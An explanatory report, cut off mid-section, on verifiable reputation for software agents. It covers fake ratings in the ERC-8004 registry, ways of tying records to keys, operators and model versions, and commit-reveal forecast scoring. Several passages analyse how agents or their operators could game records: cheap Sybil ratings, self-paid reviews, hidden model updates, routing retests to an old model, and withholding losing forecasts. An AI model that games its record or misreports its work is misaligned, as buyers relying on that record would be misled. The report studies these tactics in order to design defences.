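# Verifiable Evidence as Reputation for Software Agents: Calibration Histories, Signed Run Records and Tamper-Evident Logs

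## What a reputation must show, and why ratings between agents fail to show it

A software agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks and calls other services with little supervision. Some agents now hold digital wallets and use them to buy datasets, computing time or other agents' labour. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, places them between analytical tools and trading counterparties, and argues that markets will need ways to identify such agents, verify their work and judge their reputation. An agent's reputation is whatever a stranger can learn about its past before paying it. That information can come from earlier clients' opinions or from records of what the agent did, kept in a form that outsiders can check.

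Suppose an importer's agent has to find customs codes for 200 products by the evening and can spend $20. A public directory lists a dozen agents that advertise this skill, but the importer's agent hasn't dealt with any of them. It hires one with fifteen ratings that average 90 out of 100, the minimum the importer accepts. Wrong codes can lead to fines and held shipments, so the importer is risking much more than $20.

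The agent is the program that gets the job, and its operator is the person or company that runs it and controls its keys and machines. The relying party is whoever uses an agent's record to decide how much to trust it. Here, that is the importer, acting through its own agent. An issuer is a party that signs a statement about the agent, such as an earlier client who left a rating or an auditor who signs a report. Nothing stops an operator from posing as an issuer, and this causes most of the problems with ratings.

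### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Checkable records rest on a few cryptographic tools, which a reader can understand without the mathematics behind them.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The standard function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" with a capital into one beginning 185f8db3. The same input always produces the same string, and nobody can feasibly construct different data that produces it too. Somebody who has the hash of a 300-page report can therefore check whether a copy matches the original, no matter who sent it.

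A digital signature ties a statement to a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. If an agent signs "job 17 delivered at 14:05", anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those words, and the check fails if a single digit changes. The signature shows who vouched for the statement, but not whether the job was delivered.

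A commitment fixes a statement now so that its maker can reveal it later but not change it. To get credit for a weather forecast without revealing it in advance, an agent could write "rain in Leeds on Friday: 70%" on Monday, add a long random string, and publish the hash of the whole. On Saturday it would reveal the text and the string, and anyone could recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. Without the random string, a reader could hash the same sentence with every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

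### Five questions for any record

A relying party can use the same questions to assess any evidence about an agent, from a client's score to a signed report from a processor.

1. Whose record is it? The name on the record has to lead to the agent now offering its services, and to somebody who answers for it. An operator with a bad history may simply start again under a fresh identity.
2. Did the event happen? Praise for a job is worth nothing if there was no job.
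3. When was it recorded? A forecast written down after the result can look exactly like one written before it.
4. Is the record complete? Twenty genuine successes prove little if the operator left out eighty failures.
5. Was the work good? An agent can be who it claims to be, log every job promptly, and still get the customs codes wrong.

### ERC-8004, a public registry of agents and ratings

Ratings between agents have already had a large public trial under *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain. A blockchain is a shared database that many computers keep in sync and that allows additions but not deletions. The standard is meant to let agents from different organisations find and judge one another without a company in the middle. It defines three registries, each a small program on the blockchain.

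The identity registry gives each agent a number and a tradable token (an NFT) that points to a file describing what the agent offers and where to reach it. When the token is transferred, the agent's history goes with it. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the infrastructure company Alchemy, warns that the current operator may have bought a clean record rather than earned it.

A client leaves feedback in the reputation registry by submitting a number and up to two free-text tags that name what the number measures. The client can add the address and hash of a longer file, which may name the task and point to a payment. The contract rejects ratings only from the agent's owner and authorised operators. A client can revoke a rating, which flags the entry without deleting it, and anybody can append a reply. The contract keeps no official score, but a reader can call a function that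 returns the plain average of ratings for whichever reviewers and tags the reader selects.

The validation registry, meant for independent checks of finished work, was missing from the official deployment as of September 2026. Singh reports that its developers had withdrawn it to rework it.

The rules for leaving feedback have loosened over time. In the first draft, the hired agent had to authorise a client before that client could rate it. A later draft, which Ethereum hosts on its standards site, kept this rule in the form of a signed permission and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed contracts have neither rule. The permission was a weak safeguard because an agent could withhold it from a client likely to complain, and an operator could authorise its own wallets. According to the later draft, fake clients could still inflate an agent's reputation.

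### What 155,300 ratings contained

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation event on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from the launch of the contracts in early 2026 to 13 May. They also collected the files that registrations and ratings pointed to, the transaction fees, and related payments over x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request in digital dollars. The data included 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records. The registry has since grown a lot. In an updated version of their 2025 survey, *Web3 × AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations on 16 chains at 1 September 2026.

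Only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file with at least one declared service. About four in five registered agents had no rating.

Xiong and colleagues first looked for signs that reviewer and agent had ever dealt with each other. They sorted each rating record by the strongest evidence declared in its file, either a reference to a payment or, failing that, a link to a task. On Ethereum 98.7% of records had neither, on Base 99.3%, and on BNB Smart Chain 100.0%. In case reviewers had paid without attaching a receipt, the team checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent anyone a payment of the type that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The test is generous because it counts reviewers who paid only some other agent. But it misses free work and work paid for by other means, so it can rule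 out only x402 payments.

Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a page in a public explorer of the registries, displays a score of 100 for an agent on Base, tagged "privacy" and "efficient". The comment is a general remark that audited implementations of ERC-8004 raise confidence, and it mentions no job. A second Quicknode page, also titled *Feedback #1* (2026), displays the same comment and score a day later for a different agent on Ethereum. It is not known who wrote either one. The explorer marks both with a "hash mismatch", which may have an innocent cause, since both files are compressed and hashing the compressed version gives a different result from hashing the text.

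The numbers are hard to compare. Ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum have a median of 4 and an upper quartile of 86, because some reviewers mark out of five and others out of a hundred. On Base, the 732 records tagged "revenues" average about 1,640. The standard lets developers choose their own tags and scales, so an average across such entries does not measure any one thing.

### Who wrote them: the shared-funder test

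A Sybil identity is one of many identities that the same party secretly controls. Xiong and colleagues looked for them by tracing the funding of each reviewer's wallet, since a new wallet must receive some of the chain's own currency before it can pay fees. They found the first address to send the reviewer this currency, then that address's own first funder, and so on back to a root. They grouped reviewers with a common root into a cluster, applying the same rule across the three chains. They excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs on the chain), treating these as shared infrastructure. The test flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base.

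A common funder is strong evidence that one operator controls a group of reviewers, because an operator who wants fifty reviewers has to put money into fifty wallets, and the easy way is to send it from one place. The behaviour of the larger clusters also fits this explanation. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, roughly three quarters of all the feedback on that chain. Nearly three in four of those ratings were exactly 70, and 6,295 of them were made within 24 hours. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with one funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100.

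A shared first funder is not conclusive evidence, though. A cryptocurrency exchange pays out withdrawals from a handful of wallets, so thousands of customers who have never met can share one. These wallets are often ordinary accounts, so excluding smart contracts does not remove them, and Xiong and colleagues describe no step that removes exchanges. An application that sends its new users a small sum for fees would look equally suspicious, and the standard's designers wanted applications to cover reviewers' fees. Excluding smart contracts can also make the test miss suspicious groups. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction. The flagged total leaves this group out. The individual clusters are therefore more convincing than the headline percentages, which could be too high or too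 low.

Xiong and colleagues then deleted all the flagged feedback and recalculated every score:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with neither payment proof nor task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback they wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
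| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median points that flagged feedback had added, where other feedback remained | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

Deleting the flagged ratings leaves most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no score. Ethereum looks more like ordinary cheating. There, 81% of the rated agents that declare a working service, the ones a buyer might hire, had received flagged ratings. Where other feedback remained, the flagged ratings had raised the median score by 15.9 points. On BNB Smart Chain the change in the median was negative, which fits scripts that give everything a 70 in bulk, since nobody pays to lower their own score. Xiong and colleagues likewise read much of the activity as automated seeding.

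### What a false reputation costs

The arithmetic of averages explains why anyone can do this so cheaply. Suppose an agent has n ratings with mean m, a buyer demands an average of at least τ, and no rating can exceed a ceiling v<sub>max</sub>. Adding k ratings at the ceiling produces a new average of (nm + k·v<sub>max</sub>)/(n + k). Setting this equal to τ and solving for k gives the number of false ratings required, rounded up to a whole number:

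k = n(τ − m) / (v<sub>max</sub> − τ)

If an agent has ten honest ratings that average 85, the threshold is 90 and the ceiling is 100, then k = 10 × 5 / 10 = 5 false ratings of 100 are enough to reach the threshold. The honest ratings sum to 850 and the false ones add 500, and 1,350 divided by 15 is exactly 90. The importer's agent could have seen this record in the directory, and the average would not have shown that five of the ratings were false.

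Xiong and colleagues put the median fee for one rating on Base at $0.0027. Five ratings to win a $20 job would cost $0.0135 on Base, about $0.02 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.275 on Ethereum. These figures exclude the small transfer that sets up a new wallet, but one wallet is enough because the contract lets a reviewer rate the same agent repeatedly. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

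The price of the attack rises in proportion to the number of honest ratings but stays trivial. To raise an average of 85 over 1,000 ratings to 90, an attacker needs 500 false top ratings, which cost $1.35 on Base. Few agents have close to 1,000 ratings. Among agents rated on a 0-to-100 scale, the median agent on each chain needed only one top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

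All of that assumes a maximum rating, but the deployed contract in effect has none, because it accepts values up to 10<sup>38</sup> in either direction. One rating of 140 would lift the example agent's average to 90. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Even where scores stay between 0 and 100, a rival can pull ten ratings averaging 85 down to about 65 by adding three zeros.

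Using the median instead of the mean prevents a single absurd value from distorting the score. An attacker then has to supply more than half of the ratings, which for the example agent means eleven ratings at a total cost of three cents. No averaging method can offer much defence while ratings are nearly free.

So far there has been little money to steal. Agents on Base to which Xiong and colleagues could attribute at least one payment had received a median of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74. The median is still 259 times the price of a false rating, but the sums are small, and a buyer can also keep a first job small. The study did not determine whether manipulated scores had cost anyone money.

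### The case for ratings

Clients know things that no machine record holds. A log of the customs job could show that the agent returned 200 codes within forty minutes, but not whether it flagged the doubtful products or guessed without saying so, or whether the customs broker could use the file without redoing it. The client finds this out and can score the agent on it without having specified it in advance. An honest client's opinion is sometimes the only evidence of whether the work was good. Blockchain ratings are also reasonably good evidence of timing, since nobody can backdate or delete an entry, although the date is when the rating was recorded, not when the job was done.

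The designers did not intend anyone to rely on the raw average either. Their draft on Ethereum's site warned that unfiltered results are open to Sybil attacks, and they expected separate systems to emerge for judging reviewers. In the deployed version, the summary function does not run without a list of reviewers. An importer that knows thirty other importers can request only their ratings, and five purchased ratings then have no effect. Singh also recommends filtering by reviewer, as well as by proof of payment. Quicknode (2026) gives less weight to feedback from wallets with little history when its explorer computes a score for Sybil resistance, though an attacker could let wallets age first.

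Xiong and colleagues reply that the systems for judging reviewers do not yet exist. Filtering still works well when the relying party already knows some of the reviewers, because the registry is then a convenient place to keep the opinions of people it would have trusted anyway. A relying party that knows none of them has to judge a list of unknown reviewers instead of one unknown agent. Open markets of the kind ERC-8004 was written for will put many buyers in this position, and filtering does not work for them today.

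### Tying a rating to something that happened

Several remedies proposed by Xiong and colleagues would correct how ratings are calculated. A public list of tags would define each tag's unit and range. The standard summary would use a median or trimmed mean and cap how much any reviewer can contribute. The cap would apply both to single addresses and to clusters of wallets with a common funder, and the ban on rating one's own agent would extend to the owner's cluster. Reviewers would also either put down a deposit, which they would forfeit after losing a dispute, or have their ratings given more weight the more they have paid.

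The most important proposal is to link every rating to an interaction that others can verify, such as a completed x402 payment or an attested task. If that is too strict at first, the contract could at least record which ratings have evidence behind them and report those separately from the rest. Some participants in *ERC-8004*, the standard's public discussion thread, want to go further and replace opinions with signed measurements, or with bonds that an agent loses when it fails a job. Many of them are promoting such a product, but their complaint that feedback is easy to fake is consistent with the data.

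Proof of payment is useful only if the contract checks it. ERC-8004 has an optional field for this proof, but a reviewer can type anything into it. On Base, the shared-funder test flagged 92.6% of the records that claimed a payment and the same share of those with no evidence, so an unchecked claim carries no information. Xiong and colleagues want the protocol to confirm that the money went to the rated agent's registered wallet before the rating was made.

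Existing payment routes make that difficult. Of 669 ratings on Base that cited an x402 payment number, 668 led to one address, an escrow contract that holds clients' money until a job is finished. The deposit carries no job number, and the escrow later pays the worker at an address other than the worker's registered wallet. A strict rule would throw out these ratings along with the invented ones, unless the escrow service recorded which job each deposit was for.

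Verifying payments does not stop operators from reviewing their own agents. An operator can hire its own agent from a second wallet, pay it $20, get the $20 back through the agent's wallet, and leave a glowing review with a genuine receipt. This costs only the transaction fees and any escrow fee. To rule it out, a relying party would have to know who controls each wallet.

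## Deciding whose record it is: keys, operators and model versions

Even if the importer knew who controlled every wallet, it would still have to decide which past jobs are relevant to the next one. An agent has several parts that can change independently: a key, an operator, a domain name where clients reach it, and a model. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training, determine how it responds. The full configuration is the model together with its instructions, tools and memory. When people call two agents the same, they may mean that the agents share any of these.

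| What stays the same | What it helps to predict | What can change meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Very little by itself, except that the holder can still sign as this agent | The holder, the model and everything else |
| Operator | Honest billing, care in testing, response to complaints | The model, the instructions, the staff |
| Domain name | Where to reach the agent | The domain's owner, the software behind it |
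| Model weights | General ability | The instructions, tools, memory and operator |
| Full configuration | Quality of work on similar jobs | Outside services, the kind of job, the customs rules themselves |

The full configuration is the best guide to the quality of the work, but it is hard to hold fixed. An agent that keeps notes on past jobs has a different memory after each one, so on the strictest definition it never does two jobs as the same agent. A single hash of the whole configuration isn't much use, because correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions changes the hash as completely as replacing the model does. Separate hashes for each part let a reader see which part changed. An operator that rents a model from an AI company can't hash the weights. It knows only the model's name and version, and has to trust the company not to change the model it serves under that name.

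The registration file in the ERC-8004 draft on Ethereum's standards site has no field for the agent's model, and the owner can replace the file at any time. An AI developer objected in the discussion thread on Ethereum's forum that agents can behave very differently depending on the model they use.

### Five hundred good jobs and a new model

Suppose the customs agent has completed 500 jobs without an error, all under one key, and its operator then switches to a cheaper model. The directory still lists 500 good jobs. If the jobs were alike and independent, they are strong evidence that the old version failed less than about 0.6% of the time, since a higher failure rate would produce such a record in fewer than one case in twenty. Those 500 jobs don't show how often the new version fails. Singh warns that a model update can change an agent's behaviour overnight, but gives no measurements.

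The importer could reset the record and treat the agent as new. This is the cautious choice when errors are expensive and the model does most of the work. But it discards evidence about the operator, who has delivered on time and billed honestly 500 times. An operator who would lose the reputation built over those jobs by announcing a new model may also delay upgrades, including those that fix security flaws, or make them without telling anyone.

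Discounting keeps the old jobs but gives them less weight. This suits small changes, but the weight is a guess unless someone has measured how much earlier updates affected results. A long history can also still hide a bad update. At a weight of one tenth, the 500 successful old jobs count as 50. If the new version fails five of its first ten jobs, the weighted success rate is still (50 + 5)/(50 + 10), or about 92%.

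Splitting the record by version exposes the problem at once, because the new version's record is five out of ten. But an operator who updates every week never builds a long record for any version. An operator could also declare a new version after a bad week just to start an empty record, so the earlier versions have to stay visible.

A retest gives direct evidence about the new version. The importer, or an auditor it trusts, could give both versions 30 jobs for which a customs broker has already confirmed the correct codes. Even if the new version got all 30 right, that would rule out only failure rates above about 10%, at the same one-in-twenty standard, so a retest can catch a serious decline but can't replace a record of 500 jobs. Someone also has to pay for the retest, and the operator must not be able to recognise it and send the jobs to the old model.

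For the customs job, it makes sense to combine these approaches. Punctuality and honest billing depend mostly on the operator, so the importer can carry that part of the record over. Accuracy depends on the model and its instructions, so the importer should record it separately for each version and retest each new version before sending valuable shipments. This assumes the importer learns of the change. Unless hardware or a mathematical proof shows which model ran, the importer must rely on what the operator reports.

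### Sold and stolen identities

An agent's identity can also pass to a new owner while the software stays the same. Ethereum's first draft of ERC-8004, from August 2025, identified an agent by a domain and a blockchain address and listed transferable tokens only as a possible future direction, but the deployed version uses them. According to Xiong and colleagues, a transfer clears the address where the agent receives payments, so clients don't keep paying the old owner by mistake, but the ratings pass to the new owner.

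Transfers are public, so a relying party can look up when the token last moved and disregard earlier jobs. This rule will sometimes be too harsh, because a transfer need not be a sale. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses, apparently to hand them out to users. The rule will also miss some sales, because an operator can sell the private key, or the company that holds it, without moving the token. *ERC-8217*, an Ethereum proposal, would bind an agent's identity to another token so that the two change hands together, which would give relying parties a second token to watch.

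Letting people sell their name when they leave gives them a reason to behave well until the end, according to a model by the economist Steven Tadelis that Friedman and Resnick (2001) cite in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. But Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, find that a market in names discourages new sellers. Sellers get part of the reward for good work only when they retire and sell the name, and they value later income less than immediate income. Whether this does harm depends on the cost of entry, because a low cost tends to attract more sellers than is efficient.

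A thief who copies a private key can produce signatures as valid as the owner's. ERC-8004 limits the damage by letting the owner hold the identity token with one key and give the agent another for daily payments, so the owner can replace the agent's key if it is stolen. But a thief who obtains the owner's key can transfer the identity. The owner should publish the date of the theft, but this is useful only if an outsider recorded when each job record was made. Otherwise the thief can sign a new record and date it before the theft.

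### Fresh starts and the price newcomers pay

An operator with a bad record can abandon it and register again. Under ERC-8004 it can also move to another blockchain, where, as Singh points out, an agent starts with no reputation. The registration file can list an agent's identities on other chains, but operators fill in the list themselves and nobody verifies it, so they can leave out a chain where the agent has drawn complaints.

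Signatures don't stop an operator from abandoning a bad record by switching keys. If one key signed two records, a reader can tell that they belong together, so an operator can collect credit for its good jobs. But no signature can show that two different keys belong to different people. Anybody can generate a new key in a fraction of a second and never mention the old one.

Friedman and Resnick worked out how much this harms everyone else. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs each round, and each player cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get 0 each. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and new ones replace them, and anyone can take a new name for free.

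If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had broken this rule in the previous round, and nobody would gain by cheating. With free names, a player can cheat, collect 2 instead of 1, and return in the next round as a newcomer. If others treat newcomers well, the cheat loses nothing. Newcomers therefore have to do worse than established players in good standing, by enough to cancel the gain from cheating. This includes real newcomers, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

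Friedman and Resnick call one such arrangement "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them just often enough to make changing names unprofitable. This lowers the average payoff per round from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). The loss is about 5% if players stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1) and about 14% if they stay for four (α = 0.25).

Players could avoid dues by agreeing that everybody stops cooperating forever once anybody cheats. That threat works only in a world without accidents, because one mistake or one malicious player ends cooperation for all. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than paying dues. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone.)

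In the model, starting newcomers on low-stakes dealings is more wasteful than letting established players cheat them, though it seems kinder. When an established player cheats a newcomer, the pair's total payoff drops from 2 to 1, and part of the newcomer's loss goes to the other player. When the two don't cooperate, the total drops to 0. Friedman and Resnick's real example of dues is new eBay sellers accepting lower prices, and a new agent could likewise offer a discount.

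The model probably overstates how well dues would deter operators of software agents. Its players use one name at a time, but an operator can run fifty agents and pay the dues on all of them at once. The operator can then keep some in reserve, or advertise only those that got the best records by luck. The model also assumes that the public history is accurate, and most ratings on ERC-8004 come with no evidence that they are.

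### Ways of tying a record to somebody

A fresh start becomes less attractive when a new identity costs something, but honest newcomers have to pay that cost too.

| Binding | What a fresh start requires | Cost to newcomers | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | A new key, which is free | No fee, but buyers have reason to distrust every newcomer | Low, though anyone can link jobs signed with the same key |
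| Domain name, certificate and public log | A new domain and registration | Domain fees, setup, and a new registration for each software change | The log makes the domain and its version history public |
| Credential for a legal entity | A new company, or another one under the same control | Fees and paperwork, and individuals without a business may not qualify | High, because it names the operator and can link all its agents |
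| Deposit | Another deposit, and loss of the first if a judge rules against the operator | Money tied up, which is hardest on small operators | Low in principle, but a judge may need to see confidential work |

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of the domain-name approach. A registration authority checks that the operator controls a domain. The agent then holds two certificates. One covers the domain, as on any secure website, and the other covers the domain together with a version number. The operator has to register a new version whenever the agent's software or capabilities change. The authority enters every registration and revocation in a transparency log, a public record that outsiders can check for altered or deleted entries.

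A reader can follow one domain's reputation across versions and see when each version began. The authority rechecks control of the domain at each renewal and version change, and a monitoring service watches the domain's registration data for a new owner. If control has changed, the authority must revoke the previous registration.

The log proves only which version the operator declared, and when. Courtney and colleagues give the example of a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model while its certificate stays valid. If the supplier doesn't declare the update, the log won't contain it. When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced its plans for ANS in June, it claimed that users could verify whether an agent's code remained unchanged, which the declared version number cannot establish.

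Control of a domain doesn't identify a company either, since an attacker can register a name that resembles a supplier's and get a valid certificate for it. ANS therefore has an optional field for a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for a registered organisation. The code stays the same across domains, so a scoring service can combine the records of all agents registered under it. But an operator that doesn't want its agents' records combined can leave the field blank.

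These specifications were still unsettled in late 2026. ERC-8004 remained a draft in September, according to Singh. The ANS draft by Courtney and colleagues expired on 15 October and never had formal standing at the IETF, the internet standards body that published it. ANS joined the Linux Foundation on 10 November, with eleven supporting organisations and a seven-document specification, according to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring Verifiable Identity and Discovery* (2026).

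The Linux Foundation calls the Agent Name Service specification formalised, according to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, but the project's home page, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the published specifications as drafts under active development. People from GoDaddy, which sells domain names, hold three of the five seats on the steering committee. The first election is due within twelve months, and after it no company may hold half or more of the seats.

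A deposit can work without a name, but somebody has to decide when the operator loses the money. Friedman and Resnick point out that an entry fee needs no such judge. A fee works less well, though, when people differ in wealth. In one of their examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, and a given sum matters a hundred times less to the wealthy than to the poor. The fee would have to be more than 100 to stop a wealthy player from cheating for an extra 1, but a poor player can expect to earn only about 10 in total and won't pay more than that to enter. A deposit is easier on honest operators, who get it back, but they still have to raise the money.

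Friedman and Resnick's solution would hold people to their record without revealing their names. A trusted intermediary would give each person a single identifier for each market. It would check that the person had not already received one, then sign the new identifier without seeing it, using a technique called a blind signature. Buyers would know that the holder couldn't get a second one, and would distrust anyone without one. For software agents, the hard part would be deciding who counts as one person, because the same owner can set up several companies.

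### Fields that show when a record stops applying

A relying party can judge whether a record still applies only if the issuer has written down the facts that might change. The record should include:

- the agent's public key and registry number, its known identities elsewhere, and the date of any transfer, key replacement or theft;
- the operator's legal name or entity code and who checked it, or a statement that the operator is anonymous;
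- the domain name and the dates when this operator controlled it;
- the model's exact name and version, and whether the operator runs it or rents it;
- separate hashes of the instructions, tools and memory, or commitments to them if they are secret;
- the agent's version number and the version it replaced;
- the kind of job, and any outside rules it depended on, such as the edition of the customs tariff;
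- the dates of the first and last jobs, and when somebody other than the operator recorded them;
- for each of these facts, whether the operator merely declared it, a third party checked it, or a proof supports it;
- an expiry date, and the changes after which the issuer no longer vouches for the record.

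## Building a calibration history: committing, settling and scoring forecasts

Suppose the importer has confirmed that one operator has run the same version of the customs agent for six months. The importer still needs something in the record that it can check without redoing the agent's work. Forecasts suit this well because anyone can compare a stated probability with what happened later. One forecast proves little, since an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. But a long series shows whether the events the agent put at 80% happened about 80% of the time. Forecasters call this agreement between probabilities and results calibration.

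### Forecasts about the world and about the agent's own work

An agent can forecast outside events, such as an election result or an exchange rate, or the success of its own work. For example, the customs agent might deliver its file of codes and add that there is a 90% chance the importer's broker will accept it without changes. The same methods score both kinds of forecast, but the scores are evidence of different things.

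Election results are public, and many agents can forecast the same election, so their scores are easy to compare. A good record on such questions shows that an agent is skilled at finding and weighing public information, but not that it can classify a ceramic knife or that it notices when it has classified one wrongly.

An agent's forecasts of its own success help more directly with the importer's question of whether it can skip the checks when the agent says it is sure. But they are harder to judge. The client usually decides whether a job succeeded, and clients have different standards. Agents also do different jobs, so one that gets easy work will look better. The agent also influences the result. If it predicts a 1% chance of success and then delivers nothing, its forecast will score very well. The record therefore has to show how often the agent succeeded alongside how accurate its forecasts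 were.

### From question to published score

Suppose an agent forecasts whether a euro will be worth more than $1.20 on 29 January 2027. To get credit for the forecast, the agent and its operator would follow seven steps.

1. Fix the question. The operator writes down the event, the deadline for forecasts, and the source that will settle it, here the European Central Bank's published reference rate for that day. It also states what happens if the bank publishes no rate.
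2. Commit. The agent writes down the question's identifier, its own public key and its probability, adds a long random string called a salt, and hashes the whole text.
3. Timestamp. The agent sends the hash to somebody its operator doesn't control, who records when it arrived. A blockchain can do this, and so can a public log.
4. Reveal. After the deadline for forecasts, but before anyone knows the outcome, the agent publishes the text and the salt. Readers recompute the hash and compare.
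5. Settle. Somebody looks up the rate and applies the rule from the first step.
6. Score. A fixed formula turns the probability and the outcome into a number.
7. Publish. The operator lists every commitment with its probability, outcome and score, including forecasts that the agent never revealed.

The deadline for forecasts has to fall before the event. If forecasts for a football match close when the league confirms the result, an agent can watch the match before submitting its forecast.

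Independent timestamps matter a lot for language models because developers often test them on past questions, and the answers can leak in through training data or search results. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research by the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a system that narrowly beat a human crowd on 177 past questions. An informal check on different questions did not reproduce the result. Another paper in the review reports that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the answer doesn't solve the problem. A forecast timestamped by an outside party before the event avoids this leakage.

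Without the salt, anyone could find the probability in a commitment like the forecast of rain in Leeds by hashing every possible value. Putting several forecasts into one hash may not prevent this. Suppose a rival guesses that each of seven forecasts is a whole percentage within ten points of a known market price. An ordinary computer can try all 21<sup>7</sup> combinations, about 1.8 billion, within an hour, and the rival could then copy the forecasts before the deadline. A random 32-byte salt makes the search infeasible, but the agent needs a new salt for each commitment because it publishes the salt when it reveals the forecasts.

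Including the agent's public key in the hashed text prevents a cruder kind of copying, in which a rival submits the same hash as its own, waits for the agent to reveal the text, and then reveals the same text. The key in the copied text would still identify the agent that wrote it.

If an agent can leave forecasts unrevealed without penalty, it can make guesswork look like skill. Suppose it commits to a 90% chance of heads on each of ten coin tosses, and five come up heads. If it reveals only those five, its record shows five confident forecasts that all came true. Closing the reveal period before the outcome makes this harder, though the agent may still learn from news in the meantime which forecasts are going badly. An unrevealed forecast should therefore get the worst score that the formula allows. This is harsh on an agent that crashed or lost its salt, but readers can't tell whether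 it withheld the forecast deliberately.

### Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the most common formula for scoring forecasts on yes-or-no questions. If p is the forecast probability and x is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), the score for one forecast is (p − x)², and an agent's score is the average over all its forecasts. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, one who is certain and wrong every time gets 1, and one who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

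An unrevealed forecast should therefore receive a score of 1. If a contest treated it as a forecast of 50%, the agent would score 0.25, and would gain by hiding every forecast that gave the actual outcome less than 50%.

The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better, but there is no upper limit. The two scores differ most for nearly certain forecasts.

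| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 100% that turns out wrong receives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. A contest that uses this score must therefore limit the probabilities it accepts. The limits also make the worst possible score finite, so the contest can assign that score to unrevealed forecasts.

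Both scores are proper. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, and strictly proper if any other answer makes the expected score worse. To see this for the Brier score, suppose an agent believes that an event has probability q but says p. It expects a score of (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q:

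q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The agent can't change the second term on the right, since it depends only on q. The first term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the agent minimises its expected score by reporting q, the probability it actually believes. An agent that believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 90%, and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

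Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the score were the plain distance between p and x, the same agent would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so it would do better to claim certainty. Betting profits are also a flawed measure, because they depend on the timing and size of each bet as well as on the forecast. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites a 57-day trial in which six leading language models traded with real money on two exchanges. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, but their average loss on Polymarket was only 1.1%.

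The importer's choice between the two proper scores depends on how much rare errors matter. Suppose the customs agent is right 99% of the time but claims 99.9%. Its failures are ten times as common as it claims, yet overstating its accuracy raises its expected Brier score by less than 1%, while raising its expected logarithmic score by 25%. A proper score encourages honesty only if the agent wants the best expected score, so a prize for first place can make exaggeration worthwhile.

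### What a Brier score is made of

Two agents can get the same Brier score for different reasons. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Suppose the customs agent completes 100 jobs. Before each one, it forecasts whether the broker will accept the file unchanged, always giving one of two probabilities.

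| Forecast | Jobs | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 30% | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| All jobs | 100 | 55 | 55% |

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happened overall. With 55 successes in 100 jobs, it is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. It is highest when successes and failures are equally common, and better forecasting doesn't change it.

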